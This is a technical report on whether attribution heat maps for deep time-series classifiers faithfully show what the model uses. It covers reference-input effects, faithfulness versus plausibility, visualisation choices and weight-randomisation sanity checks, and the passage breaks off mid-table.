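# Evaluating explanation methods for deep time-series models: do heat maps show what the model uses?

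## Heat maps over time series and the claims they make

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage across a patient's chest during a heartbeat or the daily rainfall over a river basin. *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022) defines it as an array with one row per time step and one column per measured quantity. A series with one column is univariate, and one with several columns, called channels, is multivariate. A ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) with 12 leads and 500 samples per second is a 5,000 × 12 array, or 60,000 numbers.

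Deep neural networks classify such arrays (normal rhythm or arrhythmia) or forecast from them (tomorrow's river level). They consist of stacked layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's output and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the final output fits the known answers. A classifier produces one score per class, which the softmax function then turns into probabilities, while a forecaster outputs the predicted value.

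The main designs differ in how they handle time. A convolutional network slides short filters along the series and computes the same weighted sum at every position. *Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a filter of length 3 with all weights equal to 1/3, which computes a moving average. Training finds weights that respond to more useful patterns. *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) proposed a network with three convolutional layers as a standard baseline, using filters of 8, 5 and 3 steps. Each unit in the last of these layers can therefore be influenced by a stretch of 1 + 7 + 4 + 2 = 14 input steps, called its receptive field.

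A recurrent network processes the series one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. The hydrological model in *NeuralHydrology* (2019) processes 365 days of five weather variables this way. A transformer recomputes the representation of each time step as a weighted mixture of all the steps, and the weights are its attention.

None of these networks produces an explanation with its output. The usual substitute is an attribution map, a grid of scores with the same shape as the input, T time steps by C channels. Each score is meant to measure how much that point counted towards one output of the model. For the hydrological model, the grid for a single output has 365 × 5 = 1,825 scores. Plotting software turns the scores into colours and draws them over or behind the curve to make a heat map.

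### How the scores arise

Let F(x) be the output under explanation, for instance the score for one class, and let x with the indices t and j be the measurement at time t in channel j. The simplest map is the gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers:

$$G_{t,j}=\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_{t,j}}$$

It measures how fast the output moves when that one measurement moves a little.

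Gradients can miss an input's effect where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient heat map gives no credit to the network's only input.

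Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares x with a second series x′, the reference input, which stands for "no information". The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered at that point:

$$IG_{t,j}=(x_{t,j}-x'_{t,j})\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,j}}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-input example with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. This is an example of completeness, the property that the scores over the grid add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, a finite sum replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that this takes 20 to 300 calls to the network, while *NeuralHydrology* used 1,000 steps.

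Raw gradient maps also tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between inputs that no human could tell apart, and proposed to average the fluctuation away. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input n times, computes a gradient map each time and takes the mean:

$$\hat G(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}G(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

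On photographs, noise of 10 to 20% of the value range worked well, and using more than 50 noisy copies brought little further improvement. Both findings come from visual inspection, because there was no ground truth.

Activation maps start from inside the network. Take a convolutional network that pools each filter's output over time just before the output layer, let A with index k be the activation of filter k in the last convolutional layer, and let w with the same index be that filter's weight towards the class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, swapped the order of two sums in the class score:

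$$F=\sum_k w_k\sum_t A_k(t)=\sum_t\Big[\sum_k w_kA_k(t)\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the class activation map (CAM). Its values add up to the class score, apart from a constant term, so each value is one moment's share of the score. Wang and colleagues carried the formula over from images to time series.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removes the restriction to one architecture by using averaged gradients as the weights. With L positions in the chosen layer:

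$$\text{Grad-CAM}(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA_k(t)\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{1}{L}\sum_t\frac{\partial F}{\partial A_k(t)}$$

Grad-CAM marks the moments when filters that raise the class score are active. On a network built for CAM, Grad-CAM's α weights equal CAM's w weights up to a constant factor, so the only real difference is the ReLU, which discards evidence against the class. Both methods usually give each moment one score for all channels, and software stretches the map to the input's length if the layer is shorter.

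Four more methods recur in the literature on time series.

- Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* applied it to recordings of how people walk.
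- Occlusion, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), overwrites one portion of the input at a time and records how far the output falls.
- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, queries the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple, typically linear, model to the answers, with more weight on copies close to the original. The coefficients serve as scores.
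- SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows the Shapley value from game theory: a point's score is the average change in output when it joins a subset of the other points. The number of subsets doubles with every added point, so software estimates the average from samples.

For transformers, some researchers plot the attention weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts a long dispute over this practice in text models. In one set of experiments it describes, attention weights did not correlate consistently with either gradients or the effect of deleting a word.

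### The reference input and the points that cannot score

Integrated gradients multiplies an integral by the difference between a measurement and its reference value. When the two are equal, the score is zero, however strongly the output depends on that point. Smilkov and colleagues describe a related effect for photographs when maps are multiplied by the input. In their example, if 0 encodes black, the map of a correctly recognised black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

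This case is common because of how time series are usually prepared. Wang and colleagues, like many others, standardise their data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so 0 means "average". Zero is also the usual reference, and *NeuralHydrology* used a sequence of zeros. In a temperature channel with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, a reading of 30 °C becomes 2, while a reading of 20 °C becomes 0 and always gets a score of zero. A reading of 20.5 °C becomes 0.1, so its gradient must be twenty times as large as that of the 30 °C reading to get the same score.

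Suppose a network recognises a stuck sensor only by a flat stretch at the mean. If the baseline x′ is also the mean, integrated gradients gives every point in that stretch a score of exactly zero. By completeness, the scores must still add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the method assigns the whole difference to other points, and the heat map colours only points outside the stretch.

Published maps also show this pattern. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied integrated gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations whose solution loops around two lobes. All three variables showed little importance near the centre when the mean state was the reference. The formula lowers scores near the mean regardless of how the model behaves there, so the map is not evidence that the variables matter less at the centre.

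Other methods that compare the input against a fixed value also give zero attribution to points that equal that value. Occlusion with zeros changes nothing at a point that is already zero. A Shapley value with a single fixed reference gives zero to a point that matches the reference, because adding the point to any subset leaves the output unchanged. Gradients, SmoothGrad and CAM use no reference, so they don't have this problem. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the problem arises because a reference has to be a legal input. The same number then represents both a real measurement and a missing one.

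Changing the reference signal changes which parts of the input receive a score of zero. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) object that no physiological condition produces an ECG of all zeros, and use the person's resting ECG instead. Two recordings rarely start at the same phase of the heartbeat, so they shift the resting segment by up to one cardiac cycle and keep the shift that best matches the ECG being explained. For a network that recognises physical exertion, the highest scores fell on the P and T waves, the small waves before and after the main spike. These scores explain the difference between the network's outputs for the exertion and resting ECGs. Any part of the beat that matches the resting beat still receives zero, even if the network relies on it.

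*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists another option, averaging over many references drawn from the training data. A point at the mean can then receive a nonzero score, because most of the drawn values differ from it. More generally, the paper recommends publishing the reference with the map. For standardised series, it is hard to see how anyone could interpret the map without it.

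### Three claims in one picture

When a heat map marks the end of a heartbeat in red, a reader might conclude that the network's output depends on that stretch, that the stretch carries information about the diagnosis, or that a cardiologist would look there. The first claim is about the model, the second about the data and the third about human judgement, and each can be true while the others are false.

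The first claim is about faithfulness, the degree to which a map matches what the model's output depends on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models whose distinction between faithfulness and plausibility has spread well beyond that field, defines faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The third claim is about plausibility, the degree to which a map matches what a human expert expects. Researchers often measure plausibility as overlap with human annotations, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes, and this overlap can be high whether or not the map is faithful.

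The second claim, that the coloured parts of the input carry information about the diagnosis, has no settled name, and readers can easily make it without noticing. Suppose that the same abnormality shows in two ECG leads and that the network has learned to use only one. If a map colours the other lead, it marks real information about the diagnosis but misrepresents what the network uses.

An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows that one of these claims can hold where another fails. They trained an image classifier to separate doctors from nurses on the top 250 search-engine pictures of each. Grad-CAM maps highlighted the person's face and hairstyle, which an expert would have rejected as an implausible way to tell the professions apart. The second claim, that the highlighted features predict the label, held in the training pictures, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the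 nurses were women, but there was no reason for it to hold elsewhere. The network's errors were consistent with the first claim, that it used those features. It mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, and its test accuracy was 82%. The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping its size constant, and a retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The implausible map had revealed a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is meant to test.

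The reverse case, a plausible map that is not faithful, is more dangerous. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out that such a map may lead users to believe in a rationale the model does not have. Users cannot detect this from the map alone, because it looks the way they hoped it would.

Papers on time series have often moved between claims about what the network uses and claims about what looks plausible to a reader, without saying so. Wang and colleagues applied CAM to CBF, a dataset of artificial curves with three characteristic shapes, and concluded that the sharp drop mostly determines one of the classes. This is a claim about the network, but it persuades largely because the coloured region matches a shape the reader already recognises, which is evidence of plausibility. CAM does tie each value to the class score, but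 one activation summarises up to 14 input steps and does not show which of those steps, or which of their properties, produced it. Getnet and colleagues cite a study of cardiac conduction disorders in which SHAP and LIME agreed strongly with features that cardiologists had defined, a welcome result that also measures plausibility.

### Why inspection settles little

Viewers can quickly judge whether a heat map over a photograph is plausible. Theissler and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a rooster by its comb, where anyone can see whether the map covers the comb. But a time series often means nothing to a viewer without domain knowledge. Some research groups have asked specialists to judge the maps instead, which *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) describes as more costly than algorithmic evaluation.

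The grid is also less natural to look at than a photograph. Both axes of a photograph are directions in space, and neighbouring pixels usually belong together. In a T × C grid, one axis is time and the other lists channels in an order somebody chose, so a compact blob of colour may cover unrelated quantities. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) compared maps for the same samples in several arrangements. For a temporal convolutional network, the maps were readable when the series had one channel and harder to interpret when it had two or more. Some evidence, such as a frequency or a slow trend, has no single location to colour.

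When a heat map looks odd, even a specialist cannot tell whether the model relies on something odd or the explanation method misrepresents a sensible model. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical evaluation that could separate these two cases, so they argued from axioms instead.

The methods also disagree with one another. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, show two heat maps for one trained convolutional network and one 500-point series from FordB, a standard benchmark dataset. One is a gradient map, and the other comes from Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based estimate of SHAP scores. The maps differ visibly, and since the model and input are the same, the difference comes from the methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a broader comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between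 explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

They trace such disagreement to choices that users rarely see: what counts as an absent point, which reference to use, which path to follow from the reference to the input, which altered copies count as nearby, and which rule passes a score back through the layers. A small example that can be worked by hand shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a model outputs the lower of two readings, F = min(x₁, x₂), so its output is high only when both readings are high. The reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3).

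| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | effect of a tiny change at the input |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | accumulated effect along the straight path |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | average effect of adding the reading |
| Occlusion with zero | 1 | 1 | effect of deleting the reading |

Sundararajan and colleagues worked out the second and third rows, and the other two follow from the definitions. The first reading is lower, so a slight change to the second doesn't affect the output, and the gradient for the second reading is zero. Deleting the second reading reduces the output to zero, so occlusion gives it full credit. All four rows are computed correctly, and the model is fully known. The claim "the output depends on this region" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the kind of change made to the region.

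Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence of faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as their standard and reported that, averaged over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with those maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful. But both correlations are low, and occlusion is itself an explanation method whose maps depend on how it is set up. Chaszczewicz relays the general objection that scoring methods by agreement assumes one of them is already nearly ideal.

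Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so it has to be tested indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem, in which each test is a proxy with its own assumptions and the verdicts can vary between tasks and models. This report first covers how heat maps are drawn, then whether they change with the model's weights and stay stable under noise. It then covers tests that remove highlighted points, whose results depend heavily on what replaces those points. The remaining topics are synthetic data with planted features, evidence that has no single location, and interventions that test whether the model causally uses a highlighted region.

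## How resolution, smoothing, scaling and colour change what a map shows

To turn an attribution method's scores into a heat map, software stretches them to the length of the recording, often smooths them, rescales them to a fixed range and gives each value a colour. Most of these steps don't involve the model, but they can move, widen or create a hot region. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) found that naive visualisations for image models may not reflect the scores faithfully and sometimes mislead.

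### How many separate values a map contains

A gradient map has one score for every measurement, but an activation map has only one value for each position in the chosen layer. Many convolutional networks shorten the series by moving their filters in steps of two or more samples, or by pooling, which replaces a few neighbouring values with their maximum or mean. The total stride is the product of all these reduction factors.

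With a total stride of 32, the map of a ten-second ECG of 5,000 time steps has about 156 values, one for every 64 ms. With a total stride of 128, it has 39 values, one for every 256 ms, which is too coarse to separate the P wave reliably from the QRS complex, the main spike of the heartbeat. Beer, Eini-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals*, look for the P wave between 250 and 100 ms before the R-peak, the top of that spike. One 256 ms cell can hold both this whole window and the R-peak. Whether a cell boundary falls between them depends on when the recording started.

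In *Towards Understanding ECG Rhythm Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks and Attention Mappings*, Goodfellow, Goodwin and colleagues (2018) started with a network that halved the length of a single-lead ECG 13 times, until only one position was left. It classified well, but its activation map would be a single number with no location in time. They removed 10 of the 13 halvings, so that a 60-second recording of 18,000 points ended in 2,250 values, one every 27 ms. Classification stayed about as good, but each pass through the training data took roughly four times as long. For a later network, Goodfellow, Shubin and colleagues report a map resolution of 8 ms in *Rhythm classification of 12-lead ECGs using deep neural network and class-activation maps*.

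Someone explaining a finished network can draw the map from an earlier layer, which has more positions. On image models, according to *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), standard CAM methods typically give maps at earlier layers that are noisy and separate the classes less well. *Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines Grad-CAM maps from all layers and lets the user set a percentile that limits the weight of dominant layers. For a photograph of a goldfish, raising the percentile from 0 to 100 moved the highlights from fine detail to broad patterns. The network and the photograph stayed the same, so a reader needs to know the percentile to interpret such a map.

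### What a hot cell stands for

Stretching 156 values to 5,000 points requires interpolation. Nearest-neighbour interpolation repeats each value 32 times, which produces visible blocks. Linear interpolation, which Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2018, draws straight lines between neighbouring values. This adds no information, although the result looks as if the method had scored every point. The peak always falls on one of the original 156 positions.

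More elaborate upsampling can make a map look more precise. *JAFAR* (2025) reports that its learned upsampler for image features gives noticeably sharper Grad-CAM maps, and that two competing upsamplers failed to give meaningful ones. The sharpness comes from the upsampler, so it is not evidence that the classifier used such fine detail.

Even plain blocks place the evidence too precisely, because each value depends on the whole receptive field of its cell and not only on the points beneath it. For stacked filters, the length of the receptive field is

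$$r = 1+\sum_i (k_i-1)\,s_i$$

where k is the filter length in layer i and s is the combined stride of all the layers before it. Take a network whose layers all have filters of 8 steps and a stride of 2. Five layers give a total stride of 32 and a receptive field of 1 + 7 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 218 samples. At 500 Hz, the map colours 64 ms on the strength of 436 ms of signal. With seven layers, the map colours 256 ms on the strength of 1.8 seconds, nearly two heartbeats at a resting pulse of 60.

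The mismatch can be larger still. Chaudhari, Mayfield and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning augmented ECG analysis to identify biomarker-defined myocardial injury*, describe a network that has 13 convolutions with filters of 16 steps and halves the number of time steps after every second block. By the formula, a unit in its last layer has a receptive field of at least 2,851 samples, but the network takes in only 2,048. A value in the middle of an activation map from that layer would therefore depend on the entire recording but colour only 256 ms of it.

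Points near the centre of a receptive field usually have more influence than points at its edge. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2020) measured this for VGG-16, an image classifier, by averaging gradients over many photographs. The influence fell off like a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels. Neighbouring cells were 16 pixels apart, so one standard deviation on either side of the centre spanned about four cells.

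*MSTAR* (2024) reports that, on ECGs, broader receptive fields captured a wider range of frequencies but reduced precision in time. Designers therefore cannot simply choose short receptive fields to make timing more precise, because they may lose some of that frequency range.

Grad-CAM can also colour a region that has no influence on the output, because it gives each filter one weight, averaged over all positions. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained an image classifier after cutting the connections from the lower part of its last convolutional layer, so the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. They used two sets of 100 test images, each image with one animal in the part the model could use and another of the same kind in that bottom strip. About 22% of the Grad-CAM map's magnitude fell in the strip. HiResCAM, a variant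 that multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position, assigned no magnitude to the strip.

HiResCAM's stretched map had the opposite error. It was blank over 61% of the image, although the network could use most of that area. The cells still connected to the output had receptive fields that reached far down the image, which stretching the map did not take into account.

For time series, the risk from Grad-CAM's averaged weights depends on the network's final layers. If the network pools each filter's output over the whole series, every time point has the same weight towards the class, so averaging loses nothing. If a fully connected layer follows the convolutions, early and late time points can count differently, and the averages can mislead. The network in *Learnable Dynamic Temporal Pooling for Time Series Classification* (2021) pools each segment of the series separately,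 so its activation map uses the gradient at each time point instead of an average.

### One score for all channels

Activation maps usually have no resolution across channels, because the first convolutional layer adds up all channels at each moment and later layers cannot separate them. Boniol, Meftah and colleagues (2022) show this in *dCAM* with sensor recordings of two badminton strokes. CAM highlights the same time window in every channel, so the viewer cannot tell which aspect of the movement distinguished one stroke from the other.

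Sliding the filters along each channel separately gives one map per channel, but such a network cannot learn a pattern that depends on two channels at once. dCAM keeps filters that span all channels and varies the order of the channels. The input has one row per channel, and each row lists all the channels in a shifted order, so that every channel occupies every position once. After training, Boniol and colleagues fed 100 random reorderings through the network and recorded the average activation for each channel in each position. The activation changes with a channel's position if the channel matters, but not if it is irrelevant. The score of a channel at a given moment is therefore the variance of the activation across positions, multiplied by the mean activation at that moment.

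They tested this on series with planted patterns. In one task, the presence of a pattern in two channels identified the class. In a harder task, both classes contained the patterns and differed only in whether the patterns occurred at the same time. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for locating the patterns (1 is perfect), with results from one architecture (ResNet) and one data source.

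| Task | Channels | CAM | Separate channels | dCAM | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern present | 10 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Patterns coincide | 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Patterns coincide | 60 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

CAM was barely better than random scores even with 10 channels. Separate filters worked best when a single channel was enough to identify the class, but they were useless when the class depended on the relation between channels. dCAM handled both tasks with 10 channels and failed with 60. However, with 60 channels the classifier reached only 59% accuracy on two classes, so it had learned little that a map could explain.

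In an earlier study of recordings of surgeons stitching with a robot, CAM marked pulling the thread with the left hand as typical of novices. On the same recordings, dCAM also identified which of the 76 sensors was involved, the angle of the left gripper. dCAM needs a network trained on the rearranged input, so it cannot explain one that is already in use. For an existing network, gradients and occlusion give separate scores for each channel.

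### Smoothing the gradients, the layer or the picture

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the recording, not over neighbouring moments, so an isolated spike stays in the map if the gradient there is high in every copy. The noise level that suited photographs may be too high for an ECG, because the noise is scaled to the recording's range of values, which depends on the main spike of the heartbeat. If the range is 1.5 mV and the P wave is 0.15 mV high, noise at 10% of the range has a standard deviation equal to the height of the P wave.

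Filtering a finished map changes its scores without using the network. Suppose a map has a score of 1 at one time point and 0 everywhere else. A 21-point moving average replaces each score with the mean of itself and its ten neighbours on either side, so 21 points now score 1/21, or about 0.048. Dividing by the maximum brings them back to 1. The map originally marked one measurement, but now shows a 21-point plateau at full colour, which lasts 42 ms at 500 Hz. The scores add up to 21 instead of 1, so if the method had the completeness property, the picture no longer has it.

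Filtering can also change which region ranks first. If the raw map also has a group of five neighbouring points with scores of 0.3 each, far from the spike, the spike is still clearly higher. After the moving average, the group reaches 1.5/21 and the spike only 1/21, so the group gets the full colour and the spike two-thirds of it. The raw map shows where the largest single score is, and the filtered map shows where the largest total within 42 ms is. Both are legitimate, but the reader has to know which one is shown.

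Smoothing and rescaling make random scores look much more like an explanation. If the scores are independent, a 21-point moving average reduces their standard deviation by a factor of √21, about 4.6, and gives values ten points apart a correlation of 11/21, about 0.52. Rescaling then restores the full range of colour, so the map shows smooth hot regions about as wide as the filter.

Activation maps are smooth even without filtering. In an experiment on VGG-16, Kim and colleagues separated implicit smoothing, which comes from Grad-CAM's averaged weights, from explicit smoothing, which comes from Gaussian upsampling. Gaussian upsampling spreads each cell's value over the input as a bell curve as wide as the cell's measured receptive field, while bilinear upsampling interpolates linearly in two dimensions. To compare the options, they kept the top-scoring half of each photograph, masked the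 rest and recorded the average drop in the classifier's confidence, where a smaller drop is better.

| Weights | Upsampling | Smoothing | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over positions (Grad-CAM) | Bilinear | Implicit | 47.9% |
| Averaged over positions (Grad-CAM) | Gaussian | Both | 43.6% |
| Separate for each position | Bilinear | None | 79.2% |
| Separate for each position | Gaussian | Explicit | 39.9% |

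Kim and colleagues concluded that explicit smoothing alone gives the right amount of smoothing, and that adding Gaussian upsampling smooths the map twice. The figures support the preference for explicit smoothing but do not show that smoothing twice always does harm, since adding Gaussian upsampling improved Grad-CAM and slightly worsened a related method, Grad-CAM++. The gap between 79.2% and 39.9% is more instructive because the two maps start from identical scores and differ only in how the software stretches them. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, since a speckled mask makes a photograph unlike anything in the training data.

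In the same experiment, blurring the unaveraged scores with a Gaussian (standard deviation 20 pixels) gave maps much like Grad-CAM's. Part of Grad-CAM's smoothness is therefore a blur whose width nobody chose.

### Scaling, clipping and averaging

Plotting code often rescales the scores in each recording so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the scores run from 0 to 0.5 in one recording and from 0 to 0.001 in another, both maps reach full colour and look equally strong. With signed scores, rescaling also moves the zero point. A range from −0.2 to 0.6 puts a score of zero at 0.25 on the new scale, while a range from −0.6 to 0.2 puts it at 0.75, where a point that contributes nothing looks important.

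A few extreme scores can have the opposite effect and leave the rest of the map almost black. Smilkov and colleagues cap gradient maps at the 99th percentile to prevent this. In a 5,000-point ECG, the cap gives the top 50 points the same colour. If these are the tips of ten R-peaks, the map no longer shows whether one beat mattered more than the others.

In methods that divide the output among the inputs, positive scores support the class and negative scores count against it. Suppose the T wave contributes +3 and the P wave −3. Clipping at zero, as Grad-CAM does, leaves only the T wave and hides the fact that the two contributions cancel. Taking absolute values gives both waves the same colour, as if they had the same effect. For a plain gradient, the sign shows whether a higher measurement would raise or lower the output. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps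 for everyday photographs, where an object may be lighter or darker than its background, but that the sign was informative for handwritten digits, which were always white on black. An ECG is more like the digits, because upward and downward deflections can mean different things.

Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which makes the map partly reproduce the shape of the signal. Smilkov and colleagues warn that an edge in a photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient map has none. In an ECG, if the gradient is equal at the P wave and the R-peak but the R-peak is ten times as high, the R-peak gets ten times the score. For a linear model, that score is the R-peak's correct share of the output, but the map will tend to look like a heartbeat whatever the network has learned.

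Chaudhari and colleagues' network predicts from an ECG whether a blood test will find raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. They used guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back to the input. For display, they then set the remaining negative scores to zero and scaled each map separately to between 0 and 1. After looking at the maps, they chose the most active 4.1-second blocks from 4 of the 12 leads. The figure shows three positive recordings and one negative. They report that the T wave and the ST segment just before it stood out in the positive maps, while the negative map was more homogeneous, with fewer highlighted regions.

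The finding about the ST segment and the T wave is based on comparing regions within one map, so scaling each map separately does not undermine it, although choosing the most active blocks might. The evidence for a contrast between the classes is much weaker. Separate scaling removed any difference in the overall size of the scores, and clipping removed evidence against raised troponin, which a reader would most want to see in a negative recording. Only one recording represents the negative class. The three positive patients had troponin levels of 7, 23 and 50 µg/L, at least 350 times the threshold of 0.02, so their maps are a poor guide to borderline cases.

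Averaging maps over many recordings avoids picking examples, but the average is only useful if the recordings line up. If each map marks the same 100 ms of every one-second heartbeat and the recordings start at random points in the beat, the average is flat at a tenth of the original height. Beer and colleagues therefore cut out the map around each R-peak, scaled each piece to between 0 and 1, and averaged 3,839 of them. They had trained one network to avoid information about the timing of R-peaks, and its average map peaked near the expected position of the P wave.

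Aligning beats on the R-peak preserves only events at a fixed distance from it, so an event whose delay varies from beat to beat still blurs. Beer and colleagues also scaled each piece before averaging, which made weak and strong activations count equally. The average therefore shows when activation tends to be highest, but not how strong it is.

### Colour

Smilkov and colleagues report, from their own inspection of image maps, that the mapping from values to colours can strongly affect the impression a map gives. The problem with rainbow scales, which run from blue through cyan, green and yellow to red, can be shown by calculation. By the standard formula for computer screens, pure blue has 7% of the luminance of white, cyan 79%, green 72%, yellow 93% and red 21%. If a score rises evenly along the series, the brightness therefore climbs steeply from blue to cyan, dips slightly at green,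 peaks at yellow and drops towards red. The viewer sees bands with distinct edges, although the scores change smoothly. In a greyscale print, the highest scores come out darker than the middle ones.

A colour scale whose lightness rises and falls can create false edges in a map of any data, including attributions, but that does not establish how often they mislead people who read explanations. A scale whose lightness only rises avoids these false edges. Perceptually uniform scales are also designed so that equal steps in score look like equal steps in colour.

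Signed scores need a diverging scale, with a neutral colour at zero and a different hue on each side. Smilkov and colleagues used blue, grey and red to show the difference between the maps for two classes. If the scores run from −0.2 to 0.6 and the software centres the scale on the midpoint, grey means 0.2, and weak evidence for the class appears in blue, as if it were evidence against it.

### Rules for drawing the map

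A reader can judge a heat map better if the figure includes the following.

- The raw map stands beside the smoothed one. For an activation map, this means uninterpolated blocks, with the length of the receptive field in the caption.
- All maps that the reader is meant to compare share one scale. A practical choice for signed scores is a symmetric range around zero, set by the 99th percentile of absolute scores over the whole test set.
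- A colour bar shows the actual scores. For integrated gradients these are in the units of the model's output, so a reader can see whether a red region accounts for most of a prediction or almost none of it.
- A map of random scores has gone through the same filter, scale and colours. If it looks equally convincing, the smooth regions in the real map are not evidence of anything.
- A map from an untrained copy of the network has gone through the same steps.

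Which recordings are shown matters as much as how the maps are drawn. Fixing a selection rule before anyone looks at the maps, such as taking the first ten test cases of each class, prevents researchers from picking striking examples. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, 2022) proposes a way to inspect maps over complete datasets. It also warns that comparing methods at different layers of a network skews the result, so maps shown side by side should come from the same layer where the methods allow it.

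The untrained copy shows how much of the pattern comes from the recording and the architecture alone. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that when Grad-CAM is applied to a simple network with one convolutional layer, random weights and more than 20 filters, the expected score is positive wherever the input is not zero, and its guaranteed minimum grows with the size of the signal there. On an ECG, such a map would probably be hottest at the tall spikes. If the trained network's map highlights the same spikes, training may not be the reason.

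## Checking that a map changes with the model and holds still under noise

One test measures how much a map differs from one produced with an untrained copy of the network. The difference should be large, because the copy has learned nothing. A map should also stay nearly the same when slight noise in the recording leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Neither check is enough alone. Random scores differ between the two networks, but they also change when the network's behaviour doesn't. A filter that marks every steep slope in an ECG is stable under slight noise, but it produces the same map for both networks.

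### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the model-randomisation test for image classifiers. The same steps work for a time-series network:

1. Compute the map for one recording and one class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random values, as they would be before training.
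3. Recompute the map for the same recording and class, with the same settings.
4. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
5. Randomise the next layer towards the input as well, and repeat until no trained weights remain.

This cascade gives a curve of similarity against the number of randomised layers. If the curve stays near 1 all the way to the last layer, the map does not depend on anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others trained.

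Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed under the cascade. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also hardly changed. One explanation, from theoretical work the paper cites, is that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures very similar to some of these maps.

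Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores before and after randomization stayed high. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A made-up heartbeat shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose a map has one score for each of six stretches of the beat:

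| Map | P wave | Pause after P | QRS | ST | T wave | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | +2 | −1 | +9 | −5 | +6 | +0.5 |
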